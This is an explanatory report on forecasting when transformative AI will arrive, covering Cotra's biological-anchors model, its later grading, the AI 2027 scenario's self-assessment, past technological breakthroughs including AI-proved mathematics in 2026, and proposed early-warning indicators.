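The second step was to estimate how much computation companies could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. The third step was to find the year in which companies could first afford to meet each requirement.

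### A simplified version with numbers

Suppose that the largest affordable training run in 2025 is 10²⁶ FLOP (an illustrative figure), and ignore the limits on spending and progress. Spending then doubles every 2 years, or grows by a factor of 2^(1/2) = 1.41 a year. The computation each dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, or grows by a factor of 2^(1/2.5) = 1.32 a year. If algorithms also improve by a factor of 1.32 a year, the total grows by a factor of 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 = 2.46 a year. Forecasters call this total "effective compute" because it counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

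If the requirement is *R* and effective compute grows *g* times a year, the wait in years is

log(*R* / 10²⁶) / log(*g*).

The neural-network anchor with medium feedback requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 300 million times the starting amount. At a growth rate of 2.46 times a year, reaching it takes 8.48 / 0.391 = 21.7 years, which puts the crossing at about 2047. The table repeats the calculation for the other anchors. Its last column uses a faster growth rate from later data, discussed below.

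| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed | Date if *g* = 2.46 | Date if *g* = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2030 | 2027 |
| Neural network, short feedback | 15% | 10³² | 2040 | 2031 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2043 | 2032 |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2047 | 2033 |
| Neural network, long feedback | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2053 | 2036 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2063 | 2040 |

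The probability of advanced AI by a given year is the sum of the weights of the anchors that are affordable by then. At the slower rate, the first four are affordable by 2050, which gives a probability of 60%.

Cotra's full model gave an 8% chance by 2030, about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. These figures are lower than the simplified version's partly because the full model includes limits, such as one on spending. If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2025, the simplified version implies that a company would spend nearly $2 trillion on one run in 2047, several times more than 1% of current US output. Cotra also gave each anchor a wide range of values instead of a single number.

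Cotra chose a round number, 2050, as her median to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of TAI in the near future, because regulation or some other obstacle could delay it, and understated the chance for later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

### How the inputs fared

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He thinks its premises have held up remarkably well, because AI did improve mainly through companies building enormous data centres, and effective compute turned out to be a useful measure of progress. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, and he wanted to know how good premises had led to it. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with much earlier dates, so he isn't a neutral judge.

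His evidence comes from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by helping with AI research, which brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten at the time.

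Crox compared the growth rates in both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Each year, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 3.6 and algorithms were improving by a factor of 3.0, so effective compute was growing by a factor of 10.7. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, compared with 200% in the later estimate.

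The medium-feedback date in the simplified version moves from 2047 to 2033 with both faster rates, to 2036 with only the faster algorithmic rate, and to 2038 with only the faster growth in computing power. Alexander blames algorithmic progress and says that Cotra was close on spending and prices. In this example computing power matters nearly as much, though the comparison is a little unfair to Cotra because some of the 3.6-fold growth happened before 2025, a period in which she also expected a rapid increase.

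Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The dates for the lifetime and evolution anchors are 33 years apart at Cotra's rates but 13 years apart at the newer rates, so people who favor different anchors would disagree much less about when to prepare.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test but not on a system that nobody had built. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

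Her adjustment explains only part of the error. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have moved the medium-feedback date from 2047 to 2042, still six years later than the 2036 date that follows from the newer estimate. Alexander thinks the rest arose because AlexNet's task had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the large improvements on it, while more remained to be found on harder tasks.

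Crox also reran Davidson's model, whose central run had reached full automation of the economy around 2040. The newer growth rates alone moved this date to late 2034. Adding his own estimate that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024 moved it to 2028. Roughly half of the shift from 2040 to 2028 therefore came from measured trends, and the rest came from a judgement about what AI could already do, which is much harder to check. After considering faster and slower cases, he settled on about 2030.

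### Can anyone call 2050 wrong yet?

Defenders of Cotra's forecast can reply that nobody can call a date wrong before it arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out more generally that no AGI forecast has resolved, so nobody can score forecasters' accuracy on AGI. Cotra also gave a probability for every year, and her 8% by 2030 allows for an early arrival.

This is a fair defence of Cotra's date but not of her inputs. She assumed a rate of algorithmic progress for the 2020s that, on current estimates, was much too low. Someone who accepts the rest of her model should therefore expect TAI sooner than she did in 2020. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040.

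The date could still turn out right if another error cancels this one. Underestimating the compute requirement is unlikely to be enough on its own. If compute grows 10.7 times a year, a crossing date of 2047 would mean that transformative AI needs about 10⁴⁸ FLOP, more than ten million times the evolution anchor. A slowdown in growth is more plausible, since companies can't keep increasing their spending this fast for another twenty years.

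More computation may not be enough to reach human-level AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world and the ability to plan, and that human-level AI needs a different design. If he is right and the new design arrives around 2050, Cotra's date will have been correct by luck, because her model assumes that a system with enough computation will have the abilities of a brain. Evidence about growth rates can't test that assumption.

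### AI 2027 and its pace

In April 2025 five researchers at the AI Futures Project, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that starts in mid-2025 and has two endings. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027, then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work) exists by the end of the year. The group supported the scenario with separate forecasts of when AI would automate coding and what would follow. They based the coding forecast partly on METR's task-length trend.

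A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained ten independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening, there would be only a 35% chance of getting all ten. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) therefore asked how fast events were moving along the predicted path. They express this as a multiplier, where 1 means progress at the predicted pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

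For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so a simple calculation puts progress at 2/6 = 0.33 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Coding scores were well behind. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

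Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace on quantitative measures at about 65%. In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data pointed to about 75%.

The February figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories and averaging the categories gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if one category has six predictions, all at a pace of 0.9, and two others have one prediction each, at 0.4, the three categories average 0.57, but the eight predictions have a mean of 0.78 and a median of 0.9.

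Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category. This seems right if the predictions within a category are correlated. The choice noticeably changes the dates. The next table shows the scenario's timetable stretched from April 2025 at each pace. The original timetable put full coding automation in January 2027 and superintelligence a year later.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
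|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors don't expect the pace to stay constant. In February they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly, and with that slowdown included, their model put the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### What self-grading can hide

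Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own scenario as behind schedule and published a spreadsheet of their quantitative verdicts. Forecasters who grade themselves have to decide what they originally predicted. METR's 80% task-length horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of Lifland and Kokotajlo's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the erroneous graph they had shared with readers. A grader who holds forecasters to what they published would use the lower figure.

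Some of the outcomes are also the authors' own estimates. They rated AI's acceleration of AI research as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. They judged that no company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, but companies keep this information secret, and the authors say they are very unsure.

Grading the scenario's written descriptions takes even more judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that most of them were on pace. One described coding agents taking instructions through the workplace messaging services Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo saw no especially heavy use of either, but counted the prediction as correct in spirit because agents were working more independently. Luu, who graded futurists on their exact words, would probably have marked part of it wrong.

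A more basic problem is that a pace multiplier measures how fast the world is moving along the predicted path, but not whether it is on that path. If progress stalled in 2028, the multiplier would fall and the predicted dates would move later, but no particular value would show that the scenario was wrong. The authors could fix this by naming a pace below which they would abandon the scenario.

The grading also covers only the first nine months or so, when the scenario mostly continued existing trends. It includes no comparison with a simple trend extension, so it is hard to tell how much the scenario's detailed reasoning added. *AI 2027*'s most distinctive claim is that research will speed up dramatically once AI can do all the coding, and the grades for 2025 provide almost no evidence about that.

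### Forecasts that moved both ways

Observer (2026) reported that after the February grading the group had moved its AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032. The grading itself gives dates for full coding automation, a narrower milestone. Kokotajlo's median was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. After the July correction, stretching the original timetable to fit 75% of its predicted pace instead of 65% brings full coding automation forward by four months and superintelligence by seven.

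Forecasts based on computing power have a long history of large revisions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each used similar methods to predict it for the late 2020s. Over two years, Cotra moved her predicted date ten years earlier.

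### The lack of independent checks

Sarma and colleagues' main criticism of these models is that hardly anyone outside the teams that built them has tested them. They found no systematic attempt to reproduce Cotra's or Davidson's results, look for coding errors, or see how the predicted dates change under other assumptions. Critics have written thoughtful objections to Biological Anchors, but these are not attempts to reproduce it. Sarma and colleagues say they did not review the literature systematically, so they may have missed some attempts.

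Crox's report card is a partial exception, and it shows how useful outside checks can be. He compared each input with data and found a large error in a part of the model that Cotra herself had described as weak. Readers could have learned of the error years earlier if someone had followed up on her warning.

Independent checking could also catch modellers changing an input because their first result looked absurd. These models have many uncertain inputs. Estimates of how much computation a brain does, for example, differ by several factors of ten, and each factor of ten moves the date by about two and a half years at Cotra's growth rates. A modeller can easily find a defensible reason to change one input and get a date that looks more reasonable. Readers would see only the final version, and the modeller might not realise that the first result had prompted the change.

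Sarma and colleagues recommend paying separate teams, independent of the organisations whose futures they forecast, to challenge the main assumptions and compare each model's predictions with events as they happen. Such teams could check growth rates within a year or two, but checking the link between computation and human-level ability would take much longer, because nobody has yet trained a system that everyone agrees has reached that level.

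## What could be seen before past breakthroughs

Nobody can yet check a forecasting model's predicted date for human-level AI, but people can study what warning came before past breakthroughs. Statistics on past advances show roughly how often sudden ones occur, but finding out whether anyone could have foreseen them requires looking at individual cases.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

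AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, including ship size and the temperature at which materials superconduct. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the results, though one passage gives the number of trends as 37.

The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It extended the existing trend, either in a straight line or exponentially, and worked out when it would have reached the new record. For example, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If the plane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have put the record for crossing speed about six years ahead of trend.

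Ten events put a trend more than 100 years ahead and stood out clearly from earlier progress. Five others were clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead, but the earlier trend was too short or noisy for the jump to seem remarkable. On average, a trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, and such jumps accounted for about 14% of progress. AI Impacts (2015) treats these rates as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that it thought might contain jumps.

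The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the assumed curve. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

A large jump can be predictable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than plane speeds, but rockets didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. The record showed nothing unusual until the missile flew, but Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have forecast the jump.

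Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon. The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

### How long conjectures stay open

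Mathematics has an unusually clear record of waiting times, since we can date when a conjecture was proposed and, if it has been proved, when that happened. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) could not reject a very simple model in which every open conjecture has the same small chance of being proved each year, regardless of its age. They estimated the rate at 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years.

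Under this model, the chance of a proof within *t* years is

1 − e^(−0.01*t*).

That gives a conjecture a 1% chance of being resolved within one year, 9.5% within ten years and 50% within 69 years. The chance for the next year is 1% whether the conjecture has been open for 160 years or was proposed today.

Four well-known proofs listed by Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, came 8, 24, 60 and 78 years after the conjectures, an average of about 43 years. That average is too short as an estimate of how long conjectures take to prove, because it leaves out those that are still open.

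The model's prediction for the seven Millennium Prize Problems was close until August 2026. It predicts 1.6 solutions in the 26 years after 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by then. Claimed solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis followed in September and November, making two in one year even without counting OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. With six problems open, the model gives a chance of about one in 700 of two or more solutions in a particular year. The chance of this happening in at least one of 26 years is about 4%, so the old rate could still be right, but a higher rate is the more natural explanation. Hisano and Sornette had warned that mathematical discovery changed too much over time, and that they had too little data, for a meaningful conclusion about open problems.

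### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He was right about the method he had in mind, firing particles at atoms. A few hits released a lot of energy, but nearly all the particles missed.

The physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round this. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. He patented the idea but couldn't find an element that behaved this way. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to tell the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no longer much point in keeping it. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiment that revealed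 the fission of uranium.

After fission was discovered, physicists could measure their progress toward a chain reaction. In spring 1939 teams in Paris and New York found that each fission released more than one neutron. Enrico Fermi then built test piles of uranium and graphite to measure how many neutrons each neutron produced, on average, in the next generation. A chain reaction needs at least 1. Fermi measured 0.87 in September 1941 and slightly more than 1 in summer 1942, and his team started the first reactor on 2 December.

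This was an excellent leading indicator, with a known threshold and a lead time of more than a year, but it was secret. The public record of explosives contained no warning. According to Grace, the power of explosives relative to TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years, doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. That is 11 more doublings, or more than 5,500 years of progress at the old rate, close to Grace's (2015) earlier estimate of 6,000 years.

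### Computer Go

In 2014, Go was the best-known board game at which people still easily beat computers. That spring Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a computer might beat a top professional without a handicap in about ten years, though he didn't like making predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

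The measured trend pointed to an earlier date than Coulom's estimate of ten years. Katja Grace found in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. (Stones measure handicap, because the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board.) In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. At one stone a year, a program would match him without a handicap in about 2018, which was two years late but much closer than Coulom's estimate.

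In December 2014, ten months before the match with Fan Hui, researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a paper on a neural network that chose the same move as an expert player 55% of the time. It beat GNU Go, an older program, in 97% of games without looking ahead. Anyone could read the paper, and a forecaster who considered combining the network with existing programs' ability to search ahead had good reason to expect faster progress.

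The size of the jump would still have been a surprise. In DeepMind's tests, the single-machine version of AlphaGo was rated 2,890 and Crazy Stone 1,929. With a gap that large, the stronger player should win more than 99% of games. DeepMind also kept the victory over Fan Hui secret until January 2016, so Lee Sedol had about six weeks' public warning. He predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

### Protein structure

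A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape. For about fifty years, biologists wanted to predict that shape from the sequence of molecules in the chain. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and score each prediction from 0 to 100. Scientists informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

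On the hardest proteins, the winner's median score was only around 40 in 2016, after a decade of little progress. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score across all the proteins was 92. Janet Thornton, a leading structural biologist, said after the 2020 result that she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime.

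The 2018 result was a clear public warning of the breakthrough two years later. A straight-line forecast that added another 19 points per contest would have predicted scores of about 78 in 2020 and 97 in 2022, placing the breakthrough one contest too late.

A more specialised measure rose even earlier. CASP also tests whether programs can predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds, which helps to determine the protein's shape. On hard proteins, the best programs' precision rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The first of these gains came when the overall scores had hardly risen, and four years before AlphaFold 2. But this measure is easy to pick out in hindsight, and forecasters in 2016 would also have had to decide how much more precision was enough.

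### Research mathematics in 2025 and 2026

AI's progress in mathematics was publicly visible for longer, from the olympiad results of 2024 and 2025 to the rise in FrontierMath scores in 2026. In one of the early successes on research problems, an OpenAI model solved a question that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* recounts. Yet AI researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-unsolved problem.

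Specialists in fluids were less surprised that someone solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity," the mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a breakdown in the simpler Euler equations, which ignore friction, for fluid inside a cylinder. By 2023 Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found one without computers, but they had to push the fluid with an irregular force, and the prize required a smooth one.

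In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne says everyone agreed that the Navier-Stokes problem would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. He said this after the announcement, so hindsight may have affected his recollection. But the partial results are on record, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) also describes growing anticipation in recent years.

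The most direct signs appeared only days before the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August and saw unprecedented results on its benchmarks. On 1 September it heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was false; Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with a smooth force, which is not a Millennium problem. OpenAI nevertheless set its agents to work on all the open problems, and concentrated on Navier–Stokes after the agents solved a different version of the Euler problem. About 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours. NPR estimates from OpenAI's public prices that this cost $6 million to $10 million.

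Outsiders had even less notice of the solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked on the problem with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) dates the discovery to 15 November, five days before he announced it.

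The main claims had reached different stages of checking by early December.

| Claim | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a smooth outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean code compiles; mathematicians generally accept the result, but the code and the written paper don't match |
| 722 mathematical manuscripts (OpenAI) | October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors |
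| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Lean specialists certified the statement and proof on 21 November |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | No outside check reported; the proof depends on a numerical certificate that had not been released in late November |

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough public check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed that the code addresses the real problem, although Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had done so. Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately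 written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The volunteers therefore established that the theorem is true without anyone having to follow all 17 million lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that human understanding is still to come. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a forecast question that depends on the prize will stay open until at least late 2028.

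### Would anyone agree on an alarm?

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that people should not wait for a clear sign that general AI is close. The essay opens with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

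Yudkowsky thinks the students who were with others were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He argues that no such signal exists for general AI. Experts judge how far away an invention is by how hard it seems with the tools they know, and important inventions often still seem decades away five years before they arrive. At a conference in 2017, he asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. The panellists, who had been confident that general AI was far off, hesitated and gave only two examples.

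In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace doubts that embarrassment explains most of the experiment's result, since a student who sees two calm people may reasonably conclude that the smoke is harmless. She also argues that people often act on dangers that have no fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, such as climate change. She adds that warnings vary in strength, and that a group that is stuck can find other ways to start talking about a danger.

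The cases support Yudkowsky's claim about what experts expect. Coulom predicted that the breakthrough would take ten years, and it took less than two. By Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10% in 1939, three years before he produced one. The AI researchers' forecast of 2054 was off by the most.

However, useful evidence existed in most of these cases. Simple trend lines for Go and protein structure gave dates about two years too late, while prominent specialists expected a much longer wait. People also acted without general agreement, as Grace would expect. In August 1939, when many physicists still doubted that a bomb was practical, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. A government may not need an alarm if it can act on a 10% chance of a breakthrough instead of waiting for consensus, which would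 probably make it late.

None of this shows that people would agree on a sign of *general* AI, and the evidence so far favours Yudkowsky on that question. One explainer, *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, gives olympiad gold as an example of an event that could serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it meant. Yet in the spring after AI won gold, the median LEAP expert still expected AGI in 2050.

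### The cases that nobody picked

Some signs came before success in these four cases, but because all four ended in a breakthrough, they cannot be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same signs appeared and no breakthrough followed. Suppose 100 fields show steady progress on an important measure, and five of them produce a breakthrough within five years. A historian who studies only those five will find steady progress every time, although 95% of the fields with steady progress had no breakthrough in that period.

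False alarms are easy to find. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved nuclear fusion. John Cockcroft, who had helped split the atom in 1932, said he was 90% certain and talked of commercial fusion power in about twenty years. The team withdrew the claim within months. In an online discussion of the fire-alarm essay, a reader complained of similar false alarms about AI, saying it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

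## Proposed early-warning indicators and how they can be tested

To find out how often an indicator gives false alarms, researchers have to choose it in advance and count the times it appears and no breakthrough follows. They have proposed many indicators for AI but have tested very few this way.

### What the indicators measure

The table groups the proposed indicators by what they measure. The lead times in the last column are rough judgements, mostly from single cases, because nobody has measured them systematically.

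| What is measured | Example | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (computation, spending, staff) | Computation in the largest AI training runs grew 3.6-fold a year | One to three years, about as long as it takes to build a data centre and train a model in it |
| Intermediate results on which others depend | The precision of contact predictions for hard proteins rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 | One to four years |
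| Published output (papers, citations, patents) | A group of related papers increases its share of all research by 8% a year | Up to three years, minus several months of publishing delay |
| Behaviour of insiders (secrecy, hiring, investment) | American physicists largely stopped publishing on fission in 1940 | Two years before the first reactor, but perhaps only weeks in AI |

Early indicators tend to be vague. For example, a company's order for a data centre shows that it expects progress, but not which problem its models will solve. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computation and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of specific dates as weak ones. The ratings are based on how consistent a signal is and whether independent sources agree on it, so a "high" rating does not mean the signal predicts dates accurately.

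### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a sceptic about the dangers of AI, suggested watching for "canaries", named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises his list, which included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought that by the time a machine passed the full Turing test, it would be too late.

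The signs did not appear in a helpful order. One of the limited tests used Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* mentions a rise in scores from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people, and language models soon closed most of the remaining gap. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version of the full Turing test, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, though five minutes of chat is probably an easier test than Etzioni had in mind. Driverless taxis were then operating only in parts of some cities, so anyone waiting for cars that could drive everywhere would have had no warning of the Turing test result.

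### Drawing a map of milestones

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone turned Etzioni's suggestion into a method. They applied it to HLMI, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This definition sets an easier standard than the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

Cremer and Whittlestone began by interviewing 25 experts, 14 from machine learning or AI and the rest from fields such as philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. They asked what deep learning (the training of large neural networks) could not do, because researchers know the limits of their own methods better than they know the path to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They then rewrote each limitation as a milestone, which produced a list of 34, including grammar, common sense and conscious perception.

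The next step is to draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. Groups of experts are supposed to draw these maps together, discuss their disagreements and vote if necessary. But for this first trial, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, and they present it as one of many possible.

Finally, they pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows as canaries, since progress on these should make many other advances possible. The fuller version of the work, first published in 2021, also counts bottlenecks, milestones that are the only route to an important later one.

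One part of the map shows how this works. "Flexible memory" is the ability to store knowledge, find it again and change it when new information arrives. An arrow leads to it from "symbol-like representations", because a system has to compress what it sees before it can store it efficiently. Five arrows lead out of it:

- to reinterpreting old data, which requires retrieving and altering what the system stored earlier;
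- to learning from changing data;
- to learning continuously;
- to acting in environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, since the system has to remember what it did;
- to reasoning by analogy, which means comparing a new case with a stored one.

The 2020 map produced two canaries. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), the book edition of the fuller version, lists a third. The next table compares all three with what has happened since.

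| Canary | What it should make possible | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory | Unclear, though AI now writes grammatically and produces computer-checked proofs |
| Flexible memory | The five abilities above | Partly: AI systems can save notes and look them up, but the underlying model generally does not keep learning while people use it |
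| Positing unobservables (using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention) | Reasoning about causes | Probably in part: language models can discuss intentions, but critics doubt that they understand causes |

The first row shows a serious weakness. Indicators need resolution criteria as much as forecasts do, and there is no agreed test for whether a neural network contains symbol-like representations. If we infer that it must, because AI can now prove theorems, then the canary gave no warning, since we learned of it from the event it was meant to predict. If, as some say, neural networks still lack such representations, then the arrow from them to mathematics looks wrong, or at least unnecessary.

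Companies may also advance AI without reaching a given milestone. One of the 34 was "scalability", the ability to handle new features of the world without disproportionately more data and computing power. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from companies paying for far more of both. A list of what current methods can't do tends to miss advances that come from using those methods on a much larger scale.

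Still, the method has an advantage over surveys that ask only for dates, because it requires experts to state which advances they think depend on which others, and later events can prove them wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone agree that only trials can show how accurate the method is. They also warn that a canary is useful only if some time passes between it and the advances that follow, and that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

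### Forecasting which research areas will grow

Indicators based on published papers are easier to test, because there are thousands of research areas, all with old data available. IARPA's FUSE programme searched papers and patents for emerging technologies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has since published forecasts based on such indicators and later reported how accurate they were.

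Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, grouped about 105 million papers into 126,915 clusters according to which papers cite each other. They defined extreme growth as a rise of at least 8% a year, over three years, in a cluster's share of all papers. That makes the share 26% larger by the end. They gave each sufficiently active cluster a score,

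0.473 × *A* + 0.292 × *G* + 0.113 × *J* + 0.1 × *C*,

where *A* is higher if the papers are recent, *G* if the cluster's share of research peaked recently, *J* if more of its papers are in leading journals and conferences, and *C* if the citations to it are recent. They then flagged the 2,000 highest scores out of 55,975. Of the 600 clusters about AI, the method flagged 161.

Precision and recall measure how well such flags work. Precision is the share of flagged clusters that grow fast, and recall is the share of fast-growing clusters that were flagged. Rahkovsky and colleagues combined the two into one score, the number of correct flags divided by the sum of correct flags, false alarms and misses. In backtests on three periods between 2014 and 2019, the score averaged 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI, though for AI it ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. If precision and recall were equal, a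 score of 0.17 would put both at about 29%.

The live forecasts did worse than the backtests. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the model's precision was only about 10%. The combined figure cannot exceed the precision, so it was at most about 0.10, compared with 0.17 in the backtests. The pandemic, which disrupted publishing, or later changes to the data may explain part of the drop.

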